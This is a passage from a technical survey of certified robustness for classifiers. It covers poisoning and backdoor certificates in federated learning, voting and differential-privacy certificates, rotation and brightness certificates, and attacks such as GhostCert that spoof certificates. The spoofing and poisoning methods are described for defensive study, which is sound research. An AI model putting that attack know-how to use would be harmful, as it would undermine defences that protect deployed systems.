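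A more serious problem is that the formula for L used in the experiments covers only changes to the features, although the attackers also changed labels. The theorem can cover label changes if L accounts for them. In logistic regression, changing the label of an image x changes its gradient by √2 times the norm of x. An MNIST digit has a norm of about 9, so the change is about 13. In the worked case, the theorem covers a change of up to 4.12 × 1.29, or 5.3, and the tighter drift bound would raise this to 10.6. Changing the label alone therefore exceeds both limits.

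The derivation of L also assumes that each input has a norm of at most 1. Xie and colleagues describe scaling every pixel to between 0 and 1, which does not ensure this. A bound that allows for a norm of 9 is about 3.6 times as large and reduces the radius from 1.29 to about 0.36, even without label changes. Scaling whole images to norm 1 would satisfy the assumption and cut the effect of a label change to 1.4, but would change the model being trained.

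Tests by other groups suggest that certified radii are small and that choosing the noise level means trading accuracy against protection. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested CRFL against their own attack in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* and found notably small certified radii. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that stronger noise clearly lowers accuracy, while at a noise level of 0.001 a backdoor still succeeded almost every time.

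### Later certificates for federated training

*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps CRFL's clipping and noise but adds an earlier step meant to reduce the attackers' weights. Malicious clients with a common goal tend to send similar updates, so the server gives less weight to clients whose past updates closely resemble another client's. It then takes a weighted geometric median of the updates and puts the resulting weights into the CRFL formula.

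On the loan data, with 10 to 50 clients and three to five attackers, ordinary CRFL reached radii between 0.53 and 2.65 and accuracies between 64% and 74%. The new method reached accuracies between 73% and 79%, and its largest radius was about 41,000. Taken literally, that radius covers every possible trigger, because each of the 90 loan features lies between 0 and 1 and so no trigger can be larger than √90, or about 9.5.

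The gain in accuracy is better supported than the gain in certified radius, for two reasons. Zhou and colleagues report the largest radius of any test sample, which doesn't show how well the other samples are protected. Their formula also has no term for the change in honest clients' weights after an attack, a problem that also arises when CRFL uses a geometric median.

Another approach limits the number of poisoned users or samples but not the trigger. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) derives such certificates from differential privacy, and they hold whatever strategy the attacker uses. Private training can limit the influence of a client's entire data set (user-level privacy) or of a single sample (sample-level privacy). User-level privacy implies sample-level privacy with the same parameters, but deriving user-level privacy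 from sample-level privacy, by treating a user's samples as a group, can give a loose bound. Xie and colleagues argue that CRFL generally needs less noise than strong privacy does and so keeps more accuracy. However, CRFL has to assume much more about the attack. Separate work, including voting schemes such as *CARVY-FL* (2026), certifies against a number of malicious clients.

### Certifying test inputs of a federated model

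Federated training can also produce a model that resists altered test inputs. In this case all clients are honest, the attacker acts after training, and the certificate is the ordinary one from randomised smoothing.

In *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), Chen, Kailkhura and colleagues had each client train on noisy adversarial examples made to fool the smoothed classifier. They simulated 1,000 clients with 500 CIFAR-10 images each and used a tenth of the clients in every round. Certified accuracy was slightly lower than with the same training on one central data set. It hardly changed when half of each client's images came from a single class.

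*Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Alfarra, Pérez et al., 2022) tests whether clients gain robustness by training together. It certifies models against pixel changes, and against rotations and shifts of the image by adding the smoothing noise to the angle or displacement. When CIFAR-10 was split among four clients, each had enough data to train a robust model alone, but with 10 or 20 clients, federated averaging improved certified robustness to rotation by more than 20% over local training.

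They then studied personalised models, which each client makes by training the shared model a little further on its own data. Personalisation adds little if the shared model is already robust to rotated images. It helps a great deal when the clients first train together for accuracy alone and each then trains with the noise or transformations relevant to it. For small transformations, the resulting models were clearly more robust than models that clients had trained for robustness alone, without sharing. For large transformations, the two were about equally robust with 10 clients, but the personalised models were more robust with 100 clients, when each client had less data.

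Too much personalisation can also reduce certified robustness. In another experiment, each client kept its own model throughout training, with a penalty for straying from the average of all the models. Almost every strength of penalty gave better certified robustness than a single shared model. For rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty tested, which kept the clients' models closest to the average, gave the best results, and robustness declined as the models moved apart. Alfarra and colleagues split the data evenly and at random, so these results may not carry over to clients whose data differ widely.

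## How many malicious clients can federated training tolerate?

CRFL's certificate holds only if malicious clients train in the prescribed way on slightly altered samples, but a client that controls its own device can ignore those rules. Other certificates guarantee that the prediction stays the same with up to a fixed number of malicious clients, whatever those clients send the server.

There are two main ways to prove that federated training tolerates a given number of malicious clients. The server can train many models on separate groups of clients and let the models vote, or it can train with enough noise that no single client has much influence. On handwritten digits, voting has certified most test images against 100 malicious clients out of 1,000. Training with noise has produced certificates against about four malicious clients out of 200, on an easier version of the task with only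 two digits to tell apart.

### One vote per group

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, divide the clients into groups that do not overlap, train a separate model in each group with any federated method, and return the class that most models predict. At worst, a malicious client takes over its own group's model. If that model would have voted for the leading class, the attacker can switch its vote to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. With n_A votes for the leader and n_B for the runner-up, the prediction therefore survives m malicious clients if

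n_A − m > n_B + m

Suppose 500 models vote, with 300 for the leader, 120 for the runner-up and 80 for other classes. If 89 malicious clients each switch one vote from the leader to the runner-up, the leader is still ahead by 211 to 209. A 90th switch ties them at 210. FLCert breaks ties in favour of the class listed first, so the certificate covers 90 malicious clients if the leader is listed before the runner-up, and 89 otherwise.

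This count covers the worst case, in which every malicious client is in a different group and all those groups would have voted for the leader without the attack. So it holds whichever clients the attacker corrupts and whatever those clients send in any round.

The proof also requires the server to assign clients to groups by a hash of their user ID and to fix the random seed for each group. Clients cannot change this ID after registration, so attackers cannot move themselves or anyone else to another group. Without a fixed seed, a group with no attackers might vote differently in the clean run and the attacked run, and more than m votes could change.

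As with CRFL, the certificate still holds for votes the server counts after an attack, and a test image with a backdoor trigger gets the answer clean models would give it. A small trigger usually has little effect on clean models, and certified accuracy was similar with and without one.

A prediction counts towards certified accuracy only if the vote is correct and its lead is large enough to withstand m malicious clients. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups and 100 of the clients malicious, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81% when the clients held similar data and 74% when each client had more images of some digits than others. Cao and colleagues put the certified accuracy of both CRFL and a single model trained by federated averaging at zero against even one malicious client.

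### Groups drawn at random

An earlier scheme, which Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, proposed, draws the groups at random and lets them overlap. In its ideal form, the server trains a model for every possible group of k clients out of n. Write C(n, k) for the number of such groups. If m clients are malicious, C(n − m, k) groups contain no attacker. In the worst case all the others switch from the leader to the runner-up, so the prediction holds if the two vote shares satisfy

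p_A − p_B > 2 (1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k))

If 20 of 1,000 clients are attackers and each group has ten clients, about 18% of the groups contain at least one attacker, so the lead must exceed 37 percentage points.

Training a model for every group is usually impossible, since even 100 clients form about 17 trillion groups of ten. The server instead trains models for a random sample of groups and bounds the vote shares with the Clopper–Pearson interval, as in randomised smoothing. Because the same models classify every test input, Cao, Jia and Gong divide the permitted failure probability of 0.001 by the number of test inputs. The chance that any certificate in the test set is wrong is then at most 0.001.

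This strict standard limits what a sample can certify. With 500 models and 10,000 test images, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 96.8% on the leading label's share of the vote. With groups of ten clients, that bound can certify a prediction against at most 60 malicious clients. In the experiment, certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients and reached zero at 61.

If the server samples too few models, it cannot certify any predictions. With 10,000 test images, it needs at least 24 models to prove a majority, even when the vote is unanimous. FLCert's random version used 20 models on CIFAR-10 and 15 on smartphone sensor data from 30 people, and it could not certify predictions against even one malicious client on either dataset. But 30 people form only 435 pairs, so the server can avoid sampling error by training a model for every pair. Cao, Jia and Gong did this and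 certified some predictions against eight malicious clients out of 30.

Random groups can tolerate more malicious clients than disjoint groups when the vote is very lopsided. With 1,000 clients split into disjoint pairs, a unanimous vote certifies robustness to at most 250 malicious clients. If the server could train a model on every possible pair, the limit would be 292, because a pair with two malicious clients corrupts only one vote. Sampling 500 pairs lowers the limit to 270 because the certificate must allow for sampling error. That error also reduces the certified lead in closer votes, so in the FLCert experiments disjoint groups did better against few malicious clients and random groups did better against many.

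### What the extra models cost

Training hundreds of models doesn't necessarily mean more work for the clients. With disjoint groups, each client helps train only one model, and a model for two clients needs fewer rounds than a model for a thousand. Ordinary federated training might run for 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each, so each client takes part about 100 times. If FLCert trains each group for 100 rounds, its clients do the same amount of work. With 100 rounds, it certified 73% of MNIST images against 100 malicious clients, compared with 74% after longer training. Overlapping groups require more work because clients can belong to several groups, with an average of five per client in the 2021 MNIST experiment.

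The server's burden lasts longer because it has to store all 500 models and run them for every prediction. Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel.

Voting also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a few clients. Using more groups raises the number of attackers the vote can withstand but makes each model less accurate. With no attackers, a single model trained on everyone's data was more accurate than the vote.

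Finally, the server can't check how many clients are malicious. An attacker may be able to simulate many fake smartphones on one powerful computer, so a certificate against 90 malicious clients offers little assurance where registration is free and anonymous.

### When clients hold different data

Random assignment works less well when clients hold very different data. In the experiments of *CARVY-FL*, each of 100 clients had images of only two classes. A hash may produce a group in which no client has an image of a 7, and that group's model will rarely vote for 7.

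*CARVY-FL* deliberately groups clients that hold different data. Each client first trains briefly on its own data and sends the server its update. The server clusters the updates to identify clients with similar data, then forms each group by taking one client from every cluster. When the clustering succeeds, this gives 20 groups of five clients, and each group covers all ten classes.

With 50 MNIST images per client, certified accuracy stayed above 80% for up to five malicious clients, compared with two for FLCert. It stayed above 60% for up to nine, compared with three. With 20 votes, no class can be certified against more than nine malicious clients except the first in the list, which wins ties.

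These numbers assume that the groups are fixed, which is doubtful under attack. The server forms the groups from clients' updates, including those from malicious clients, and *CARVY-FL* acknowledges that attackers may influence which cluster they join. Its certified accuracy covers every placement of attackers within given groups. But a false update could also change how the server clusters and groups the honest clients. Models in groups without any attacker would then change too, so an attacker could affect more than one vote.

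Clustering can fail even without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, clustering failed in one trial in ten at two of the four data sizes, producing 25 groups instead of 20 and lowering certified accuracy.

### Limiting each user's influence with noise

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, by a group around Chulin Xie, who also led the work on CRFL, derives its certificates from differential privacy. Training satisfies user-level privacy with parameters ε and δ if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one user's entire data, and any set E of possible models,

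P(model from D is in E) ≤ e^ε P(model from D′ is in E) + δ

Instance-level privacy has the same definition, except that D and D′ differ in a single sample.

To achieve user-level privacy, the server clips each client's update to a maximum l2 norm, sums the updates and adds Gaussian noise proportional to that maximum. A malicious client gains nothing by scaling up its update, because the server clips it afterwards. The privacy parameters grow with every round, and the server tracks the total.

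The proof follows Lecuyer and colleagues' proof for pixels, with users in place of pixels. Because training is random, the certificate applies to a class's expected confidence, which is the model's confidence in that class averaged over all possible training runs. F_A is the expected confidence for the leading class, and F_B is the expected confidence for the runner-up.

If k users are malicious, applying the definition k times turns ε into kε and δ into δ(e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1). This step is known as group privacy. Putting these values into the safety condition of the pixel certificate and solving for k gives

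k < K = (1/2ε) ln[ (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

When δ is close to zero, this simplifies to K = ln(F_A/F_B)/(2ε). For ε = 0.5 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.1, K is ln 8, or about 2.08, so the prediction tolerates two malicious users. Each of them can divide the leader's confidence by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, and multiply the runner-up's by at most the same factor:

| Malicious users | Leader's confidence, at least | Runner-up's confidence, at most |
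|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

With three, the two ranges overlap and the proof fails, although no actual attack need succeed.

For tasks with only two classes, a simpler argument certifies robustness to at least as many malicious users as the formula does. The two confidences add up to one, so the leading class wins as long as the runner-up stays below one half. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 and ε = 0.5, three malicious users can raise the runner-up to at most 0.45, so the prediction does not change. The formula gives K = 2.20 and certifies only two. The simpler argument applies to the main experiments of Xie's group, which all use two-class tasks.

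### Too much privacy, or too little

For fixed confidences, a smaller ε gives a larger K, but it also requires more noise in training, which makes the model less accurate and brings the confidences closer together. K is therefore largest at an intermediate ε. On MNIST images of zeros and ones, divided among 200 users, Xie's group could certify robustness against the most malicious users, about four, at an ε of about 0.63, where ordinary accuracy was 97%. The best values were lower for harder tasks, at 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for judging whether tweets were positive or negative. The method could certify robustness against fewer malicious users when users' data differed more.

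The value of δ also affects K. Xie's group set δ to 0.0029 on MNIST. With ε = 0.63, the formula then gives K = 4.5 even for a completely certain model, so the four users they certified are close to the limit.

Those figures treat the confidences as exact, but Xie's group estimated them by training 1,000 models. A bound with 99% confidence lowers the top class's estimate by 4.8 percentage points and raises the runner-up's by the same amount, which reduces the ceiling from 4.5 to 2.3.

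Training many models also weakens privacy, because each run draws on the same data. By the simple accounting that Xie's group use, the total privacy loss is ε times the number of models, so 1,000 models at ε = 0.63 give a total of 630, which offers no meaningful privacy. On CIFAR-10, they report a compromise that certifies robustness against up to four malicious users with a total privacy loss of about 10, but with only 80% confidence.

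### Counting samples instead of users

To get instance-level privacy, each client clips each sample's gradient and adds noise during local training. The formula for K still applies, but k now counts poisoned samples, whether they belong to one client or several.

This version assumes that attackers run the training program as written, with its random sampling and noise, although they may alter their data in any way, including the labels. Xie's group argue that this assumption is realistic because client devices often run a program supplied in advance. The certificate does not cover a client that modifies the program or sends a made-up update, whereas user-level privacy covers both.

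On MNIST with an ε of about 0.4, instance-level privacy certified robustness to up to about 12 poisoned samples. User-level privacy with a similar ε certified robustness to several malicious users, each of whom could poison all of their data. The comparison is approximate because the instance-level experiment had only ten clients.

### Certified attack inefficacy

Xie's group also propose a second criterion, certified attack inefficacy, which limits an attack's overall success instead of protecting each prediction. They define a cost that the attacker wants to reduce. For a backdoor, this is the model's average error on images with the trigger, measured against the class the attacker wants, so a low cost means a successful attack.

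Let J be the expected cost after clean training and J′ the expected cost after an attack by k users. If the cost is never negative and δ is close to zero, group privacy gives

J′ ≥ e^{−kε} J

With ε = 0.5, two malicious users can't bring the cost below about 37% of its clean value. By the same inequality, halving the cost takes at least two malicious users (ln 2/0.5 ≈ 1.4), and reducing it to a tenth takes at least five.

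In the experiments, stronger privacy always raised the guaranteed minimum for the attacker's loss, even at noise levels that reduced the number of certified predictions. A certified prediction needs a clear gap between the right class and its rivals, but the attacker's loss can stay high even if the model has learned little. The guarantee therefore has to be read alongside ordinary accuracy.

Xie's group compared the bound with real attacks, including backdoors and swapped labels. Multiplying the malicious updates by 50 or 100 hardly helped the attackers, because the server clipped the updates. The measured loss, which the attackers try to minimise, was close to the bound when there were few attackers but well above it when there were more, so either stronger attacks exist or the bound is too pessimistic.

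### Using the whole privacy curve

A single pair of ε and δ describes a training procedure incompletely, because the same procedure satisfies many pairs, some with a small ε and a large δ and others the reverse. Its privacy profile, δ(ε), gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives a tighter certificate from the whole profile. Let p_A be a lower bound on the leader's probability, p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's, and δ(ε) the profile for the complete attack. The prediction is safe if

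max e^{−ε}(p_A − δ(ε)) + max e^{−ε}(1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1

where each maximum is over all values of ε, including negative ones. The first term is a lower bound on the leader's probability after the attack. The second is a lower bound on the probability that the runner-up does not win. If they add up to more than one, the leader must still be ahead. Negative values of ε bring in the argument that certified a third user in the two-class example.

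The method also calculates the profile for R added or removed samples directly, instead of starting from one sample and applying group privacy. It treats each combination of additions and removals separately, which takes R + 1 calculations. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this certified more predictions than an earlier Rényi divergence analysis of the same private training.

Privacy profiles can also be combined, so one certificate can cover an attacker who poisons the training data and then alters the test input. One example in the paper joins a partition vote to randomised smoothing. Suppose the trainer divides the samples among 100 models, and 90% of the votes on noisy copies of a test image go to class A. An attacker who alters ten samples can corrupt at most ten models. In the worst case all ten had always voted for A, which leaves A with 80 of the other 90 votes, or 88.9%. To keep a majority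 of all 100, A needs 55.6% of those 90. With noise of σ = 0.5, the certified l2 radius is therefore

0.5 × (Φ⁻¹(0.889) − Φ⁻¹(0.556)) = 0.54

compared with 0.64 if nobody has poisoned the training data.

These certificates are measured in samples and assume centralised training, so they do not yet apply to federated training. The partition argument should also apply to FLCert's disjoint groups, where one client likewise affects only one model. User-level private training is another natural candidate for an extension, since it adds noise to clipped client updates much as centralised private training adds noise to clipped gradients. Both extensions would need their own proofs and tests.

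Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) combine privacy with robustness to malicious clients in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*. They show that their training method converges with high probability, without several restrictive assumptions that earlier proofs needed. Convergence describes the training process as a whole, so malicious clients might still be able to change the prediction for a particular input.

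## Which attacks does a norm ball leave out?

Most certificates for altered inputs cover a norm ball, the set of all changes up to a given size. Researchers chose small balls mainly to represent changes that people can't see. Many harmless-looking changes fall outside them, including a slight rotation, a sticker or a reworded sentence. An attacker can also use an unaltered input that the model already gets wrong.

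### What the norm was meant to measure

The norm solved the problem of labelling altered images. A photograph of a panda still shows a panda after an imperceptible change, so a tester knows the right answer without asking anyone. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) recall in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the researchers who introduced this test, including their co-author Ian Goodfellow, meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to realistic attacks.

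A norm is a poor measure of what people notice. If a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is black on the left half and white on the right, shifting it one pixel sideways changes 672 values by the full range. Hardly anyone would see the difference, but the change has an l2 norm of 26, while the largest radius in the ImageNet results above was 3.0. Brightening the whole photograph by a tenth of the range gives a norm of 39, and a sticker of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value by half the range gives 43. One picture can also look almost identical to the original while another at the same l2 distance looks badly damaged.

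Norm balls suit text even less well. Mangal and colleagues mention attacks that change a sentiment classifier's prediction by replacing words with synonyms, and no obvious norm measures the distance between two synonyms.

Many attackers also don't need to hide their changes. Gilmer's group looked for a real system where attackers would have to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers also want the stream to evade detection. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

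Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for MNIST digits, a network trained to withstand l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only the background and left the digit legible, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled it after a median of six queries, and the attacker did not need to know its weights, design or training data. Enlarging the ball would not help, because a ball big enough to contain the background changes would also contain images of other digits.

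### Certificates for rotation, brightness and blur

Some of these changes have only one or two parameters, such as an angle or a brightness level, and a certifier can bound those parameters instead of the changes to each pixel. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) does this with transformation-specific smoothing.

For brightness, the smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many copies of the image, each brightened or darkened by a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Two successive brightness shifts add up to a single shift, so the smoothing proof applies with brightness in place of position. The prediction stays the same for every shift smaller than τ Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is about half the full range when τ = 0.4 and the predicted class gets 90% of the votes. On the photograph, a shift of 0.4 has an l2 norm of 155, but the certificate covers only changes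 that shift every value equally.

Rotation is harder, because a computer has to estimate new pixel values whenever it turns an image. Two turns of 15 degrees therefore give a slightly different picture from one turn of 30. The method has three steps:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles across the range.
2. Certify each rotated copy against l2 changes with ordinary smoothing, and check that all copies get the same class.
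3. Prove that the image at any angle in between lies within the certified radius of one of the copies.

The third step uses a Lipschitz bound on how fast the picture changes with the angle.

This gave the following results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The last column shows how an undefended network did against the strongest attack that Li's group tried. That network classified 74% correctly without any attack.

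| Permitted change | Certified accuracy | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 70% | 18% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 61% | 0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 52% | 8% |
| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 50% | 46% |
| Rotation, up to 30 degrees | 30% | 37% |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 26% | 50% |
| Rotation up to 30 degrees, brightness up to 20%, and l2 change up to 0.05 | 27% | 14% |

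The benefit is large for brightness, contrast and blur, but doubtful for rotation and scaling on ImageNet, where the smoothed network scored only 38% and 36% under the same attacks. Li and colleagues explain that rotation or scaling alone is a weak attack and that their method lowers ordinary accuracy. The case for certifying rotation is much stronger on CIFAR-10, where the certified figure was 64%, compared with 21% for the undefended network.

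Each certificate covers only specified transformations. The last row of the table combines three kinds of change, but its pixel budget of 0.05 allows only about a thirtieth of a brightness level per pixel value if the attacker spreads it evenly over the photograph. Certification also took between 200 and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Nobody has a complete list of the changes that leave a picture's meaning intact, so certifying them one family at a time will always leave some out.

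### Why an altered input can have a certificate

An attacker who moves an input beyond its certified radius may reach a point where the wrong class has a larger certified radius. The linear classifier from the first section, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, assigns the point (2, 1.1) to the positive class with a certified radius of 0.08. Suppose that class is correct, and an attacker moves the point a distance of 1 straight towards the boundary and across it, to (1.4, 0.3). The score there is −4.6, so the classifier returns the wrong class with a certified radius of 0.92, more than ten times the original radius.

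Both certificates are true. The two balls have different classes, so they cannot overlap, and the attacker must move the input by at least the sum of their radii, here 0.08 + 0.92. A wrong answer with a large certificate therefore requires a large change as measured by the norm, though people may still not notice it.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) warned in *Et Tu Certifications* that adversarial examples can be certified, and *Position*, the 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, builds a general argument on that warning. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different class. Researchers usually describe this as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is accurate only if the input is clean and its predicted class is correct. In use, the input may itself be an adversarial example, and the nearest input with a different class may be the clean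 original.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate is not evidence that an input is untampered. They say that expecting altered inputs to get smaller certificates, because attackers tend to stop just past the boundary, is a heuristic with no theory behind it. They worry that a company that believes its model is "certified" will drop its other precautions, and that certificates will provide "more security theater than actual security". They also note that attackers can use certificates to guide their search.

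### Spoofed certificates

Experiments support the warning about that heuristic. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, searched for altered images that would look natural, get the wrong class and also get a large certified radius. They attacked smoothed classifiers at several noise levels and compared the average radii:

| Test set | Noise level σ | Unaltered images | Altered images, wrong class |
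|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10 the altered images had the larger radii throughout, so a defender who put more trust in larger certificates would have preferred the attacker's images. The ImageNet results are weaker than the paper's text suggests, since the altered images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. The attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have done better.

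Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, a deterministic method that certifies robustness to l-infinity changes by tracking the range of values each layer can produce. With a budget of 2 brightness levels, the networks misclassified but still certified between 46% and 50% of the altered images, on average. They correctly classified and certified only 42% to 46% of the unaltered ones.

These attacks needed large perturbations. Vo, Haq and colleagues, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2026), tested whether smaller ones would work. Their attack, GhostCert, assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the noise level. They ran it on ImageNet against three smoothed defences: a single network, an ensemble of three, and DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a transformer. For each defence and noise level, they attacked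 100 photographs that the defence had correctly classified and certified, allowing l2 changes of 2 to 10.

GhostCert produced a wrong class for nearly all the photographs when attacking the ensemble at σ = 0.25, compared with about 40% for the 2020 attack. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of photographs and the 2020 attack on just over 20%. Against DensePure at the same noise level, GhostCert succeeded on 30% to 100% of photographs, depending on the budget. In one example, a photograph had a certified radius of 0.40, and GhostCert's change of norm 4 gave it a wrong class with a certified radius of 1.23. The 2020 attack needed a change of norm 13 to reach a radius of 1.14 on the same photograph.

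More noise helped the defender somewhat. At σ = 1.0, the spoofed radii on the ensemble fell below those of the original photographs, and attacks aimed at a particular class succeeded less often. But an attack that fails to force a particular class can still do damage by making the network abstain, as 84% of such attempts on the single network did with a budget of 2 at σ = 0.5.

It is less clear how visible the changes are. Vo's group asked online workers to compare pairs of altered images, and the workers chose GhostCert's image as more natural than the older attack's in 58% to 74% of comparisons. They did not have to tell altered photographs from originals, so this does not show that people would miss the changes. The budgets are modest in size, though. Even the largest is below the l2 norm of about 12 that results from changing every value by 8 levels, a common limit.

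Vo and colleagues stress that the certificates remain valid, as the sum of the two radii implies. A defender could stop any spoof within GhostCert's budgets, apart from smoothing's small chance of error, by rejecting every input with a certified radius below 10. But this would also reject almost every unaltered photograph, because current certified radii are far smaller.

### The case for certifying norm balls anyway

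Mangal's group knew most of these objections and still defended the work. They concede that the norm-bounded attacker is too weak in one respect, because real attackers don't have to keep to such a limit, and too strong in another, because few can set every pixel exactly. Their main argument is that resisting small changes is a minimum requirement. If meaningless noise can change a network's label from panda to gibbon, the network relies on something other than what makes an animal a panda, and it would be odd to trust it with rotations or stickers. They also argue that larger training sets alone are unlikely to fix this, because natural data almost never contain adversarial examples.

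Defenders of norm balls also ask what would replace them. People care whether two images mean the same thing, but nobody can define that in a form that allows a proof. A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker could fool it along with the classifier, which would make the certificate worthless. This is a strong argument against demanding certificates for "all imperceptible changes", but a weaker defence of norm balls in particular, because a rotation angle or a brightness shift can be defined just as precisely.

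They also answer that methods for norm balls are the foundation for other certificates. Transformation-specific smoothing supports this, since its rotation certificate is a chain of ordinary l2 certificates. They cite findings that training for norm-bounded robustness can improve robustness to other changes, but the evidence is mixed. Gilmer's group drew the opposite conclusion from the evidence up to 2018, and the protection clearly didn't carry over to their background attack on MNIST.

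Mangal and colleagues prove that no input which passes a check at prediction time is an adversarial example, while Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate gives no information about whether an input is adversarial. The two theorems are compatible because the first assumes that the attacker stayed within the certified distance and the second doesn't. GhostCert's images are adversarial and pass the check, but they don't contradict the first theorem because the attack moved them further than the certified distance.

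The value of a certificate in practice depends on whether anything limits the attacker to the budget. Where nothing does, as when a stranger uploads a whole file, the certificate rules out one class of attacks, but the attacker can choose another. Cullen's group accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to mislead buyers. Their objection is to how people describe certificates, and it does not weaken the case for the research.

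A minimum requirement can still not be worth meeting if it makes the model worse at everything else. Mangal and colleagues argue that this conflict is avoidable when inputs of different classes lie far enough apart, and they expect Lipschitz training to narrow the accuracy gap. For now the gap is wide on ImageNet, where LipNeXt classifies at most 57% of unaltered photographs correctly.

### An attack that changes nothing

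Attackers can exploit those errors on unaltered photographs. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an ordinary, unperturbed input and hopes the model gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable, because each made some errors on its test set. Defences that raised the error rate to gain robustness made this attack easier.

An attacker can easily find an unaltered photograph that a smoothed classifier gets wrong. The best smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.5 classifies 79% of unaltered photographs correctly, so an attacker who submits ten at random has a 91% chance that it will misclassify at least one. An attacker with a copy of the model can test photographs in private and submit only one that it misclassifies. Gilmer's group found people doing something similar for fun, using ordinary objects, including a granola bar and a traffic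 cone, to fool a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog.

No stability certificate of any radius can exclude this attack, because the attacker leaves the input unchanged. A zero perturbation lies in every norm ball and in every range of angles or brightness shifts, and the model's wrong answer may itself be certified as stable.

Certified accuracy counts errors on unaltered inputs, but only as a share of a random sample. An attacker who picks a photograph the model already misclassifies can succeed every time without altering it. A bound on how much an attacker can change an input therefore doesn't limit which input the attacker can choose.

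Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much ordinary errors matter for security, in a dissent printed in the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. A standard gradient attack reaches only a tiny part of the space of possible images, yet it finds an error almost every time on an undefended network. He wanted designers to weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack by how often they expect attacks. In one comparison, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers made up at least 7.1% of the traffic.

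His criterion makes the attacker's choice of starting input more important, because an error that an attacker can look up in advance is easy to find and repeat. How much choice the attacker has depends on the system. A person trying to pass a face scanner has one face to start from, whereas a spammer can send any message that carries the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker trying to get past a filter for prohibited pictures can start from any prohibited picture.

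## What changes when the attacker chooses the target?

A sound certificate holds no matter who chose the input. If a photograph has a certified radius of 0.5, no smaller perturbation changes its predicted class, whether the photograph came from a random test set or an attacker picked it from thousands. However, target selection, the attacker's choice of which input, class or client to attack, undermines inferences about risk from certified accuracy.

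The certified accuracy at radius r, A(r), is an average whose value depends on how the inputs are drawn. An attacker who looks for inputs with small certified radii samples them differently, so A(r) does not describe certified accuracy on the inputs the attacker chooses.

### The weakest of ten candidates

Suppose certified accuracy is 70% at the attacker's budget, as it was for the best smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier at radius 0.25. A random target then has a 30% chance of being misclassified or uncertified. If the attacker has ten independently drawn targets and any one of them would do, the chance that all ten are correctly classified and certified is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The attacker therefore has a 97% chance of finding at least one that is misclassified or uncertified.

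With n independent candidates, the chance of at least one exposed target is 1 − A(r)ⁿ:

| Certified accuracy | 1 candidate | 3 candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |

Keeping the chance below 5% requires a certified accuracy of 99.5% when the attacker can choose among ten candidates, and 99.95% when there are a hundred. No ImageNet or CIFAR-10 classifier described so far comes close to either figure at a useful radius.

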